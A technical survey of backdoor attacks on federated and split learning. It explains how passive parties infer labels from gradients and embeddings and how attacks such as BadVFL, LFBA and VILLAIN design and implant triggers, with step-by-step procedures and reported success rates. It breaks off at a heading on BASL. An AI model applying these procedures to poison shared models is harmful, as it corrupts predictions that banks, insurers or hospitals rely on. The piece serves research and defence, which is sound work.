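# Backdoor attacks on federated and split learning: how triggers are designed, optimised and activated

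## How models are trained across several parties and what a backdoor needs to work

Federated learning and split learning are methods for training one machine-learning model on data that several organisations or devices hold and will not pool. For example, hospitals cannot freely exchange patient records, and phone owners may not want their messages copied to a data centre. The raw data stay where they are, and the participants instead exchange the model's parameters or the numbers that a neural network produces partway through its calculation.

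A backdoor is a hidden rule that one participant trains into the shared model. The model behaves normally until its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and then it outputs the attacker's chosen answer, called the target class. Keeping data private makes the backdoor easier to hide, because nobody can inspect every participant's training samples. It also limits the attacker, who may not have access to the labels or most of the network, or control over how contributions are combined.

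Horizontal federated learning, vertical federated learning and split learning all use ordinary neural-network training but divide the work among the parties in different ways. A forward pass runs a sample through the network's layers to produce a prediction. A loss function measures how far the prediction is from the correct label. A backward pass then computes the gradient, which indicates how to adjust each parameter to reduce the loss.

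### Horizontal federated learning

In horizontal federated learning, parties that record the same kinds of information about different subjects train copies of one model, and a server combines the copies. *Federated Machine Learning* (Yang, Liu et al., 2019) gives the example of two regional banks with almost entirely different customers. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore et al., 2016) sets out the standard procedure, developed at Google with mobile phones as the parties, or clients. In each round, the server sends the current parameters to a random fraction of the clients. Each one runs gradient descent on its own samples, often for several passes, and returns the updated parameters. The server averages them, and the next round starts from the average.

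A client therefore sees the complete model whenever the server picks that client. It also sees the features and labels of its own samples, but not other clients' data. The server sees no data, but it can see each client's update unless the parties hide individual updates with encryption or secret sharing. Once training ends, every client has the finished model and can run it alone.

### Vertical federated learning

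In vertical federated learning, the parties hold different features of the same samples. Yang and colleagues give the example of a bank and an online shop in the same city that share most of their customers. The bank records income, spending and credit rating, while the shop records browsing and purchases, and they want one model that predicts who will buy a product. If the shop also holds the labels, which record who actually bought, it is the active party and the bank is a passive party.

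The two first work out which customers they share, using a cryptographic matching procedure that does not expose the rest. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*, describe the training step that follows, here with the bank and shop filled in:

1. The shop picks a batch of customer IDs and sends them to the bank.
2. The bank runs its records for those customers through its bottom model, a network with parameters $\theta_b$, and sends the shop the resulting vector, the embedding $e_b$. The shop computes an embedding from its own features.
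3. The shop joins the embeddings and feeds them to the top model, which outputs a prediction. The shop compares this with the label to get the loss $\ell$.
4. The shop updates the top model and sends the bank one thing, the gradient of the loss with respect to the bank's embedding, $\partial \ell / \partial e_b$. The bank multiplies it by $\partial e_b / \partial \theta_b$ (the chain rule) and updates its bottom model.

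The bank never receives the labels, the loss, the top model or the shop's features, and it may not know what the model predicts. But the gradients contain some information about the labels, which an attacker can try to recover through label inference.

Deployment differs from the horizontal case as much as training does, because neither party owns a complete model and both must take part in every prediction. When the shop wants a forecast for a new customer, it asks the bank for an embedding and has to use whatever it receives. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an insurer that buys data from a maker of wearable devices. A dishonest device maker could add a trigger to one applicant's embedding and get an ineligible application approved. A malicious client in horizontal learning has no such ongoing access to other people's predictions, so it needs the trigger to be in the input already,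 for instance as a sticker on a photographed road sign.

### Split learning

Split learning began as a way for a data owner with little computing power to train a network with help from a more powerful server. Gupta and Raskar (2018), in *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents*, cut one network at a chosen layer. The client runs its samples through the layers before the cut and sends the activations and labels to the server. The server finishes the forward pass, computes the loss, runs the backward pass down to the cut and returns the gradient at the cut, which the client uses to complete the update. The arithmetic is the same as in ordinary training, so the model is the same. Multiple clients take turns, each starting from the client-side parameters that the previous one left.

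Split learning requires far less computation from each client than federated learning. In *Split learning for health*, Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues (2018) report 0.15 teraflops per client for split learning and 29.4 for federated learning when 100 clients train an image classifier on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes).

In the plain version of split learning, the client sends its labels to the server, though labels such as diagnoses can be as sensitive as the data. In a three-part version, often called U-shaped, the labels stay with the client. The client runs the first layers and the last few, and the server runs the middle. The server returns its output to the client, which makes the prediction, computes the loss, and sends a gradient back through the server's layers. Pu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Dullahan*, call the two versions label-sharing and without-label-sharing.

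Vepakomma and colleagues also describe a version for vertically divided data, in which a radiology centre and a pathology centre each run their own first layers and a server joins the outputs. This is essentially the bank-and-shop arrangement, and researchers use the two names interchangeably, so where the labels start out is a better guide than the name. In Gupta and Raskar's algorithm, the client owns the labels and could send false ones. Khan and Michalas (2025), in *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, assume that the plain protocol puts features and labels on opposite sides, and conclude that a client has trouble building a backdoor there. Their conclusion fits the vertical version but not Gupta and Raskar's original.

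### The backdoor objective

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, write the attacker's aim as a loss with two terms. For a model $f_\theta$ and a single target class $\tau$ it becomes

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \ell\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big) \;+\; \sum_{(x,y)\in D_p} \ell\big(f_\theta(\varphi(x)),\,\tau\big).$$

The first sum is over the clean data $D$ and is low when the model's outputs are correct, so minimising it keeps the model useful and the attack unnoticed. The second is over the poisoned samples $D_p$. The function $\varphi$ puts the trigger into a sample, and the loss is low when the model outputs $\tau$, whatever the true label $y$. In some attacks $\varphi$ changes nothing, because the trigger is a feature that already occurs in the data. For example, the attacker may want the model to classify every green car as a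 frog.

A malicious horizontal client can minimise both sums directly, since it has the whole model and its own labelled samples. A passive party can compute neither sum because, as Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro (2023) point out in *BadVFL*, it has no access to the loss function and cannot pair a triggered sample with a label of its choosing. It controls only the embeddings it submits and how it updates its own bottom model, and it has to use these so that the active party's honest training links the trigger to the target class as a side effect.

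In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker puts the trigger on samples from other classes and relabels them as the target class, while in clean-label poisoning every label stays correct. A common clean-label method is to put the trigger on samples that already belong to the target class, so that the model learns to associate the trigger with that class. Horizontal clients can use either kind of poisoning, as can a client in three-part split learning, which keeps its own labels. A passive party can use only clean-label poisoning, and to use the method above it must first find out which samples belong to the target class.

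The poisoning rate is the share of training samples that the attacker alters. Studies of horizontal federated learning also need to report the share of clients that are malicious. If all clients hold the same amount of data, and a tenth of them are malicious and each poison half of their samples, then 5% of all the data carries the trigger.

### Measuring success

Nearly every study reports two figures. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that it assigns to the target class. An attack needs both to be high. Zhao and colleagues compared nine vertical attacks in a common set-up, including VILLAIN, which adds a fixed pattern to embeddings. On the 18-class dataset KUHAR, VILLAIN had an ASR of only 0.04% and cut main-task accuracy from 62.93% to 12.43%, a drop that an active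 party would be very unlikely to miss.

ASR is hard to compare across studies because they count different inputs. If the test set includes samples that already belong to the target class, the model will assign many of them to that class without any help from the trigger. A trigger that does nothing would then score around 10% in a balanced ten-class problem and around 50% in a balanced two-class problem.

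Some published figures look like this floor. In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, the attack BAEVFL reached an average ASR of 33.33% (one third) on a three-class vehicle dataset and 5.56% (one eighteenth) on KUHAR. When every test input counts and the ASR is averaged over target classes, it takes these values if the attacker's choice of target does not affect the predictions.

*Is the Trigger Essential?* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) measures attack success both over every input the attacker manipulated and over only those that truly came from the class the attacker meant to attack. For BadVFL on CIFAR-10 with four passive parties, the first rate is 9.19% and the second is 0.00%. The attacker guessed labels correctly only about a fifth of the time, so it had altered many inputs from other classes, possibly including the target class itself.

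### Where the attacker sits

The table sets out what each position in the protocol allows. An attack may use much less than its position permits.

| Position | Labels | Features | Full model | Gradients | Inputs at inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal client | Sees and can change those of its own samples | Sees and can change all features of its own samples | Receives all of it; can return any altered version | Computes its own; does not normally see other clients' updates | Controls only what it feeds to its own copy |
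| Passive party (vertical) | None | Its own features, for every shared sample | Its own bottom model only | Receives those for its own embeddings; can alter them before updating | Supplies its own embedding for every query |
| Split-learning server | Receives them in the label-sharing version, not in the three-part version | None; receives embeddings | Its own layers only | Computes those it sends to the client; can alter them | Can alter whatever passes through its layers |
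| Aggregating server (horizontal) | None | None | All of it; can change it before sending it out | Receives clients' updates, unless encryption hides them | None, where clients run their own copies |

Most work on horizontal backdoors assumes an honest server and a few malicious clients, according to Nguyen and colleagues. The server has drawn more attention as an attacker in split learning, where it has plenty of control over training but no raw samples on which to place a trigger. Pu and colleagues restrict their attacking server further. It leaves all embeddings and gradients unchanged during training, because a suspicious client might check them, and alters only its own layers afterwards.

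The table covers only the access that the protocol grants. Nearly all vertical attacks also assume some outside knowledge, usually a few labelled samples (auxiliary data). Liu and colleagues call this assumption realistic because partners agree on a training objective and typically share some example data beforehand. Zhao and colleagues reply that the active party has no duty to disclose anything about the task, and that none of the vertical attacks they reviewed is feasible without such knowledge. Whether the assumption is fair probably depends on the contract. For example, a bank that joins a project to predict shopping knows roughly what the labels mean, while a data supplier that answers queries by customer ID may not.

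### Three conditions for activation

A backdoor is implanted when the model learns during training to link the trigger to the target class, and it is activated when that link changes a prediction at inference. Three conditions must hold for an implanted backdoor to be activated.

**The model must have learned to link the trigger to the target class.** This is hard to verify. Liu and colleagues tested VILLAIN with four passive parties on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The trained model assigned 99.50% of the target-class samples carrying VILLAIN's trigger to the target class, but the ASR at inference was 1.89%. They interpreted this as a sign that the backdoor had been implanted but failed to activate. However, the model may never have learned the link, because those samples already belonged to the target class and a model with no backdoor would have classified nearly all of them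 the same way (main-task accuracy was 96.37%).

A high ASR can also mislead, because an attack can succeed without a backdoor. Liu and colleagues' own attack does not alter training. At inference, the attacker replaces its embedding with an amplified version of a typical target-class embedding, which succeeded on 93.97% of manipulated MNIST inputs in the same four-party setting. Attributing an attack's success to a backdoor in vertical federated learning therefore requires testing the same trigger on an unpoisoned model.

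**A backdoor needs the trigger at inference to resemble the one the model learned.** In clean-label poisoning, the trigger appears beside genuine features of the target class during training, but beside features of another class at inference. The bottom model also changes throughout training, so the same mark can produce different embeddings at the start and end. Liu and colleagues add that attackers who want to avoid detection make only small changes to the training embeddings, so ordinary differences between training and test data can be larger than the trigger.

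**The attacker's contribution must outweigh the others'.** In horizontal federated learning, this requirement applies during training. The server averages the poisoned update with honest ones, which can cancel most of its effect, and later rounds of honest training weaken what is left. At inference, no other party's contribution dilutes the trigger, because the finished model processes the whole triggered input.

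In vertical learning, honest parties' embeddings still counteract the attacker's at inference because each carries evidence for the true class. The attacker's share of the top model's input shrinks as parties are added. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments on satellite images, it was half with two parties and 6.25% with sixteen. The attack by Liu and colleagues shows the effect of this dilution fairly clearly because it does not depend on a learned trigger. Its success rate on the image dataset CINIC-10 was 100% with one passive party and 54.25% with 32, even though the attacker amplified its embedding to compensate. Part of that fall may be because the attacker also holds fewer features with 32 parties, so its estimate of a typical target-class embedding is poorer.

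## Finding samples of the target class with few or no labels

A passive party cannot change labels, so it has to put its trigger on samples that already belong to the target class. Choosing samples at random would not work, because in a balanced ten-class dataset nine in ten would belong to other classes and the top model would not learn to link the trigger to the target class. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so at a poisoning rate of 1% the party has to find 500 images of the target class, such as trucks, without seeing any labels.

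The attacker can search the embeddings its own bottom model produces or the gradients the active party returns. The gradients are more direct evidence because the active party computes them from the labels.

### How a gradient reveals a label

The leak is plainest when the active party has no trainable layers of its own, a case that Liu, Yi and Chen (2020), in *Backdoor attacks and defenses in feature-partitioned collaborative learning*, work through. Each bottom model outputs one number per class, and the active party adds these up across parties to get a score $h_j$ for each class $j$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

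$$S_j = \frac{e^{h_j}}{\sum_k e^{h_k}}.$$

The usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, is $\ell = -\log S_y$, where $y$ is the true class. Substituting the softmax gives $\ell = -h_y + \log \sum_k e^{h_k}$. When we differentiate with respect to $h_j$, the second term contributes $S_j$ for every class, and the first contributes $-1$ for the true class only:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_j} = \begin{cases} S_j & \text{if } j \neq y,\\ S_j - 1 & \text{if } j = y.\end{cases}$$

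Every party receives the same gradient vector because the scores are a plain sum of the parties' outputs. For example, if the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the gradient is (0.2, −0.5, 0.3) when the true class is class 2 and (0.2, 0.5, −0.7) when it is class 3. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so only the true class can have a negative entry, and the passive party can read the label from the sign. This works from the first batch, whether or not the model's prediction is right. But the attacker learns only that a sample belongs to "class 2", and needs outside knowledge to find out what class 2 means.

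The trick works only if the vector has one entry per class, as Lee, Fang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning*, and the attacker sees a separate gradient for each sample. *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning* (2021) deals with protocols that reveal only the average gradient over a batch, where the attacker must first recover the individual labels by an optimisation procedure called gradient inversion.

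The active party can add trainable layers to prevent labels from being read directly, as Liu, Yi and Chen recommend. In their experiments, it joins the embeddings and passes them through a 32-node layer before the output. The entries of an embedding then no longer correspond to classes, so their signs do not directly indicate the label.

### What a linear top layer lets through

Some label information still gets through. Suppose the top model is a single linear layer with a weight matrix $W$ that has one row $W_j$ per class. The score for class $j$ is then $h_j = W_j \cdot e$, where $e$ is the joined embedding, and the chain rule gives

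$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial e} = \sum_j \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_j}\, W_j = \sum_j S_j W_j - W_y.$$

In the example with true class 2, this is $0.2W_1 - 0.5W_2 + 0.3W_3$. The attacker receives the part of this vector for its own embedding. Without knowing $W$, it cannot solve for the label, but it can compare gradients across samples. The row $W_y$ contributes in the same direction to the gradients of all samples with label $y$.

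Xuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning*, simplify the gradient to the true-class row $W_y$ alone. This drops the minus sign, the factor $1 - S_y$ and all the wrong-class rows. The first two omissions are harmless because the method compares gradients by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. This measure ignores length and does not change if both vectors flip sign.

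The wrong-class rows affect the cosine similarity between gradients. For example, a model might misclassify two samples of class 2, giving the first a probability of 0.9 for class 1 and the second 0.9 for class 3, with the remaining 0.1 on class 2 each time. Their gradients are $0.9W_1 - 0.9W_2$ and $-0.9W_2 + 0.9W_3$. If the rows are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine similarity is 0.5, whereas the simplified formula predicts 1.

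The full formula may also explain why the signal fades. A model that has barely begun training gives every class roughly the same probability, so samples with the same label get almost identical gradients. Later in training, its errors differ from sample to sample, and the gradients of correctly classified samples shrink towards zero. Zhao and colleagues found that gradients cluster by class only early in training, which fits this explanation. Embeddings, by contrast, become useful only once the bottom model has learned to extract information from the features.

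### BadVFL: from one known sample to hundreds

Xuan and colleagues call their attack BadVFL. It is a different method from the BadVFL of Naseri and colleagues, which infers labels from embeddings. The attacker here needs one sample that it knows to be in the target class, and uses it to find others by a procedure called source data detection:

1. The attacker trains honestly until the known sample comes up in a batch, and records the gradient it receives for that sample. It updates this record each time the sample comes up again.
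2. In each batch, it picks five other samples at random and submits the known sample's features in place of theirs. This is feature replacement.
3. When the gradients for those five come back, it computes the cosine similarity between each one and the recorded gradient.
4. If the similarity is above 0.6, it marks the sample as belonging to the target class. It stops when it has enough samples or has tried all the training data.

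Feature replacement helps because the known sample and the candidate then differ only in the other party's features and possibly in the label. The top model's predictions for the two should therefore be closer, which gives the wrong-class rows more similar weights. *VFLIP* (2024) describes a related test for the VILLAIN attack. This test also swaps embeddings but uses the size of the returned gradient instead of its direction.

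With ten balanced classes, finding 500 target-class samples means testing about 5,000 candidates, even if the procedure misses none. Testing five per batch takes 1,000 batches, or about two and a half passes through CIFAR-10 with batches of 128. This could be a problem if the gradients are informative only briefly.

Xuan and colleagues found that detection was mostly accurate on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs. When the target class was "cat", the procedure also picked up a few dogs, presumably because the two look alike. These errors had little effect on the attack, plausibly because a trigger that appears beside the target label most of the time still predicts it well.

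Once the attacker has found samples of the target class, it must also get the top model to learn the trigger. If it only adds a trigger to pictures of trucks, the model can still recognise them by their ordinary features and may not learn to rely on the trigger. Xuan and colleagues address this with source data perturbation, in which the attacker replaces its own features for each target-class sample with those of a random sample from the same batch, and then adds the trigger. For example, the attacker's half of a "truck" image might show half a frog with a small white square on it. Across the poisoned samples, the square is the only thing in the attacker's half that consistently appears with the label "truck".

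This is still formally clean-label poisoning because no label has changed. But within the attacker's half, it works much like dirty-label poisoning, because the features of one class appear with the label of another. The other party's half continues to show a real truck, which the top model can still use.

Perturbation made a large difference in two-party tests at a poisoning rate of 1%. Xuan and colleagues do not say whether their attack success rate excludes test inputs that already belong to the target class.

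| Dataset | Classes | ASR without perturbation | ASR with perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 46.16% | 94.98% |
| ImageNet | Many | 44.13% | 93.15% |
| BHI (breast tissue images) | 2 | 87.9% | 99.11% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 2 | 63.3% | 98.97% |

The two-class results are less impressive than they look, because a useless trigger could score around 50%. Main-task accuracy on CIFAR-10 barely fell, from 80.96% without an attack to 80.69%. It did not matter whether the replacement features came from the same batch or from the whole dataset. On ImageNet, ASR fell once the poisoning rate passed 3%. Xuan and colleagues think that too many mismatched features make the top model rely on the other party instead.

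### Label-Free Backdoor Attacks

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Label-Free Backdoor Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, try to remove the need for even one labelled sample. Their method, LFBA, relies on the same property of the gradients. If samples with the same label receive similar gradients, the attacker can group samples by gradient, treat a group as a class, and poison the samples in it.

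Shen and colleagues found that the model tends to underfit the trigger because it is learning the original features, which is the same problem that perturbation addresses. LFBA therefore selectively switches poison samples to disrupt that learning and make the trigger more useful to the model, while maintaining accuracy on clean data.

Sources disagree on whether LFBA needs knowledge of the labels. Zhao and colleagues list it among the attacks that require knowledge of the target class. Both positions seem partly right. Grouping can show that certain samples belong together, but not which group contains the approved loan applications, and an attacker who wants approvals needs to know that. Zhao and colleagues suggest that future attacks could give every group its own trigger, then send triggered queries after deployment and watch the responses to learn what each trigger does. This requires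 implanting several backdoors at once, which they found much harder, and it works only if the attacker can observe the outcomes.

Zhao and colleagues compared nine attacks, including LFBA and the BadVFL attack by Xuan and colleagues. The floor in the table is one divided by the number of classes, which is the ASR of a trigger with no effect.

| Dataset | Parties | Classes | Floor | BadVFL (Xuan and colleagues) | LFBA |
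|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 10 | 10.0% | 57.19% | 26.33% |
| Satellite | 16 | 4 | 25.0% | 26.23% | 21.08% |
| KUHAR | 2 | 18 | 5.6% | 6.76% | 7.86% |
| PTB-XL | 3 | 5 | 20.0% | 73.60% | 78.37% |
| Vehicle | 2 | 3 | 33.3% | 93.27% | 95.06% |
| NUS-WIDE | 5 | 2 | 50.0% | 99.15% | 98.36% |

Both attacks work well on the last three datasets but have almost no effect on Satellite and KUHAR. BadVFL's result on CIFAR-10 is also far below the 94.98% in the original paper. The two studies differ in several ways, including the optimiser and the length of training, but the top model is a likely cause of the gap. Xuan and colleagues mainly used a linear top model, while Zhao and colleagues used one with a hidden layer.

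### When label inference fails

Hidden layers in the top model weaken the gradient signal. Xuan and colleagues tested one, two and three hidden layers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their attack got worse with depth, and they attributed this to wrongly identified samples. In the linear formula, every sample's gradient is a mixture of the same fixed rows. A hidden layer with on-off units instead passes the gradient back through different units for different samples, so two samples with the same label can receive gradients that point in different directions, which might explain the errors.

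Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, tried to infer labels by classifying gradients. Accuracy was very low even on MNIST with two parties, sometimes below random guessing, and was no better early in training than late. These results are hard to reconcile with those of Xuan and colleagues. The difference may be partly because Liu, Xu and colleagues used a multilayer top model and a method that did not rely on feature replacement.

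Adding noise to the returned gradients also interferes with the comparison. In Xuan and colleagues' tests, noise with a variance of 0.001 cut BadVFL's ASR on CIFAR-10 to 30% with a negligible loss of main-task accuracy. On ImageNet, a variance of 0.0001 stopped the attack but also lowered main-task accuracy by nearly 20%, so the active party would have to tune the noise for each task.

Once the bottom model has learned something, the attacker can use its embeddings instead. Liu, Xu and colleagues tested clustering the embeddings and model completion, which uses a few labelled samples to fine-tune the attacker's bottom model into a classifier. In each pair of figures below, the first is the share of labels inferred correctly when the bottom model extends nearly to the end of the network, and the second is the share when the active party takes over three layers earlier.

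| Dataset | Classes | Clustering | Model completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 94.72% → 85.54% | 96.46% → 93.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 37.93% → 18.66% | 43.22% → 29.20% |
| CINIC-10 | 10 | 44.31% → 13.78% | 52.75% → 26.48% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 72.96% → 20.50% | 83.94% → 64.53% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 55.50% → 36.33% | 79.82% → 64.65% |

The setting behind these figures favours the attacker, because the only passive party holds all the features. Even so, clustering on CIFAR-10 with the earlier cut is right less than 20% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Moving the cut earlier looks like an attractive defence for the active party because it does not reduce main-task accuracy. However, Liu, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that honest passive parties' embeddings then go through fewer layers and may reveal more of the raw features.

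The number of classes does not seem to be the main obstacle. Both methods do better on 43 kinds of traffic sign than on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, probably because signs of the same kind look very similar. Having more classes does leave fewer samples in each, so the attacker has to search longer to find enough.

Whether the classes match visible differences in the data may matter more. Liu, Xu and colleagues tested this by giving the same images new, coarser labels, such as odd or even for MNIST digits. They report that model completion fell from 93.90% to 18.66%, and conclude that its earlier success was largely an illusion. But the second figure is adjusted. They divide accuracy by the 50% that guessing would achieve on the new task and multiply by the 10% it would achieve on the old one, so a perfect attack would score only 20%. The unadjusted accuracy is 93.3%, almost the same as before,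 so the MNIST result does not support their conclusion. Their SVHN result supports it better, because clustering there did fall to the level of guessing.

More parties should make embeddings less informative, because each party holds fewer features. Liu, Xu and colleagues measured the mutual information between layer outputs and labels, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For the last layer of the bottom model, it fell markedly as the number of passive parties rose from one to 14 or 16. They also offer a proof that this information increases with depth, so that the mapping to labels is learned mostly in the top model. However, the proof equates the label with the network's final output, which is the model's prediction rather than the true label. A bottom model can make the information its features hold about the true label easier to extract, but it cannot add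 to it. The measured fall with more parties does not depend on the proof.

In Lee and colleagues' attack, several malicious parties pool their features to infer labels without using the server's gradients. Pooling partly makes up for each party holding only some of the features.

To test how accurate label inference must be, Zhao and colleagues manually controlled the quality of LFBA's labels. On Vehicle, where LFBA's own inference works well, lowering label quality by 20% could cut ASR by more than 25%. This is a much larger drop than Xuan and colleagues' remark about stray dogs would suggest, though that remark concerned a few errors rather than one in five. LFBA's inference fails on PTB-XL, a set of heart recordings, but the attack still reached an ASR of 78.37% there, so it can succeed despite poor inference. On Satellite, LFBA failed even with the true labels.

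## Fixed triggers in inputs and embeddings

Once an attacker has found samples of the target class, it needs a trigger to put on them. The attacker chooses a fixed trigger's pattern in advance instead of training it. An input trigger changes the raw features before they enter the network, such as by adding a white square to the corner of a photograph, putting an odd word in a film review, or setting one column of a bank's records to a particular value. An embedding trigger changes the bottom model's output vector by adding a pattern to it or replacing it.

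### Who can use an embedding trigger

An embedding trigger is useful only to an attacker that still supplies embeddings at inference. A passive party does this for every query, but a horizontal client does not, because the finished model computes every internal vector itself. *Beyond Corner Patches* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) therefore assumes that the attacker can only present inputs to the deployed model, for example by having someone in sunglasses stand in front of a camera.

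Embeddings also give the attacker more freedom. As Zhao and colleagues note, they have no equivalent of the valid range of pixel values. Suppose the top model is a single linear layer, and let $W_j^a$ be the part of the row for class $j$ that multiplies the attacker's embedding. Adding a trigger $E$ to that embedding changes the target class's score, relative to the score of the true class $y$, by

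$$(W_\tau^a - W_y^a)\cdot E.$$

If the model has linked the trigger to the target class, this number is positive, and the attacker can increase it by making $E$ larger. An input trigger has to pass through the bottom model first, and its brightness is limited by the maximum pixel value, which a white square already has.

On the Satellite dataset, Zhao and colleagues found that embedding triggers tended to beat input triggers, with either two or sixteen parties. But the attacks they compared differed in more than the position of the trigger.

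### How VILLAIN works

Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *VILLAIN*, designed an attack for a passive party that knows one sample of the target class. It first finds more such samples by embedding swapping:

1. The attacker trains honestly for several epochs (full passes through the training data).
2. When sample $i$ comes up in a batch, the attacker sends its real embedding and records the gradient $g_i$ that comes back.
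3. The next time sample $i$ comes up, the attacker sends the embedding of the known target-class sample instead and receives a new gradient $\hat g_i$.
4. It marks sample $i$ as belonging to the target class if

$$\frac{\lVert \hat g_i\rVert_2}{\lVert g_i\rVert_2}\le\theta \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert g_i\rVert_2\le\mu,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is the length of a vector and $\theta$ and $\mu$ are thresholds.

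This works because the gradient is short when the model's prediction is nearly right and long when it is badly wrong. Giving one truck another truck's embedding leaves the prediction roughly right, but giving a frog a truck's embedding makes the prediction conflict with the label, which produces a long gradient. The limit $\mu$ probably helps because a frog that the model misclassified before the swap already has a long gradient. The swap might not lengthen it much, and the ratio alone would then make the frog look like a truck.

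Bai and colleagues argue that the label can be inferred only from a gradient's length, not its direction. This seems too strong, since Xuan and colleagues identified target-class samples from direction alone. Direction is probably useful early in training, and length once the model predicts well.

Swapping every sample would be slow and disturb training. The attacker therefore trains a small classifier on its embeddings to guess which samples belong to the target class, and swaps only the most likely ones, such as 14 in each CIFAR-10 batch of 128. It uses the results of each round of swapping to improve the classifier. The attacker also varies the embedding it swaps in, drawing at random from samples it has already identified.

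The attacker then adds a trigger $E$ to the embeddings of the samples it has found:

$$E = M \otimes (\beta\,\Delta), \qquad \Delta = [+\delta,+\delta,-\delta,-\delta,+\delta,+\delta,\dots].$$

The mask $M$ contains ones at the positions the trigger may change and zeros elsewhere, and $\otimes$ multiplies element by element. The attacker selects the positions whose values vary most across samples, and $\delta$ is the average standard deviation at those positions. The factor $\beta$, 0.4 by default, sets the trigger's strength. For example, if the selected elements have an average standard deviation of 2, the trigger raises or lowers each element by 0.8.

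Bai and colleagues describe the selected elements as the most important ones, but standard deviation measures only how much an element varies. An element that varies a lot often, but not always, carries information that the top model uses. Their stated reason for choosing these elements is that a change is harder to notice where values already vary widely.

During training, the attacker also tries to strengthen the backdoor by randomly dropping some positions from the mask and multiplying the trigger by a random number between 0.6 and 1.2. This should stop the top model from overfitting to one exact version of the trigger. At inference, the attacker uses the full trigger without randomness.

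The attacker also raises the learning rate of its own bottom model before it starts poisoning, then lowers it for the attack. A bottom model that learns faster can supply useful information sooner, which should lead the top model to rely more on the attacker's embedding. The server may assign a learning rate, but it cannot easily check that a party uses it.

### VILLAIN's results

Bai and colleagues tested VILLAIN on four image datasets and two financial ones, at a poisoning rate of 1%. By default, two parties each held half the features. The second column shows how many of the samples the attacker marked as target-class actually belonged to that class, and the remaining columns show ASR. The last column is for 16 parties on the image datasets and six on the financial ones.

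| Dataset | Correctly marked | Replacement trigger, 2 parties | VILLAIN, 2 parties | VILLAIN, 4 parties | VILLAIN, 16 or 6 parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.03% | 96.53% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 87.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.08% | 23.66% | 98.68% | 98.57% | 23.57% |
| ImageNette (photographs) | 90.41% | 32.39% | 92.79% | 80.64% | 36.89% |
| CINIC-10 | 93.19% | 64.56% | 99.55% | 84.98% | 37.32% |
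| Bank Marketing | 94.05% | 59.43% | 97.84% | 91.26% | 76.91% |
| Give-Me-Some-Credit | 95.18% | 92.27% | 100.00% | 89.55% | 66.17% |

The two-party average is 98.1%. Main-task accuracy hardly changed, with the largest drop on CIFAR-10, from 78.29% to 76.87%. Bai and colleagues do not say which test inputs they used to calculate ASR, but they probably left out those already in the target class. Their weakest baseline scored 9.15% on Bank Marketing, which has two classes. If they had included every input, a trigger with no effect would have scored about 50% there, because they averaged over both possible targets.

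The replacement trigger overwrites part of the embedding with the fixed values 1, −1, 1, −1, 1. The attack using it inferred labels in the same way as VILLAIN, so the large gap between the two on CIFAR-10 must come from the poisoning. However, it is not clear that adding is better than overwriting, because the replacement trigger was only five elements long and had no randomisation, which could also explain the gap.

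The trigger seems to matter more than the precision of label inference. When Bai and colleagues kept VILLAIN's trigger on CIFAR-10 but used an older inference method that was right 76.35% of the time, the attack success rate fell only to 84.96%.

Other tests varied one part of the set-up at a time:

- **Trigger size.** The attacker's embedding had 64 elements, and ASR was high on all datasets when the trigger covered at least 16. Randomisation helped large triggers. For small triggers, Bai and colleagues recommend limiting it, because they are already hard to implant.
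- **Poisoning rate and strength.** The attack still worked at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. A stronger trigger raised ASR, especially on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, with almost no effect on main-task accuracy.
- **Top model.** ASR stayed above 90% with three to seven layers. The way the server combined embeddings made more difference. Averaging them instead of joining them cut ASR on Bank Marketing to 70.68%.
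- **Input triggers.** With a trigger of size three in the raw features, ASR was above 98% on every dataset except ImageNette. There it rose from 41.69% at size 14 to 98.66% at size 42.

The input-trigger result suggests that the position of the trigger matters less than Zhao and colleagues' comparison implies, at least with two parties.

With eight parties, ASR fell to 65.59% on CIFAR-10 and 59.12% on CINIC-10, although Bai and colleagues say it remains high up to that number. With more parties, the attacker supplies a smaller share of the top model's input and identifies the target class less reliably. On CIFAR-10 with 16 parties, only 65.39% of the samples it marked as the target class were correct. The failure that Liu and colleagues found on MNIST occurred with only four passive parties.

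VILLAIN also failed in a two-party re-test by Zhao and colleagues, where its ASR on CIFAR-10 was 9.99%, no better than a trigger with no effect. The choice of network is unlikely to explain all of this, since Bai and colleagues found little change across five bottom models and five depths of top model. Zhao and colleagues also used a different optimiser and embeddings of 512 elements instead of 64, and either might be responsible.

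### BASL: replacing the whole embedding

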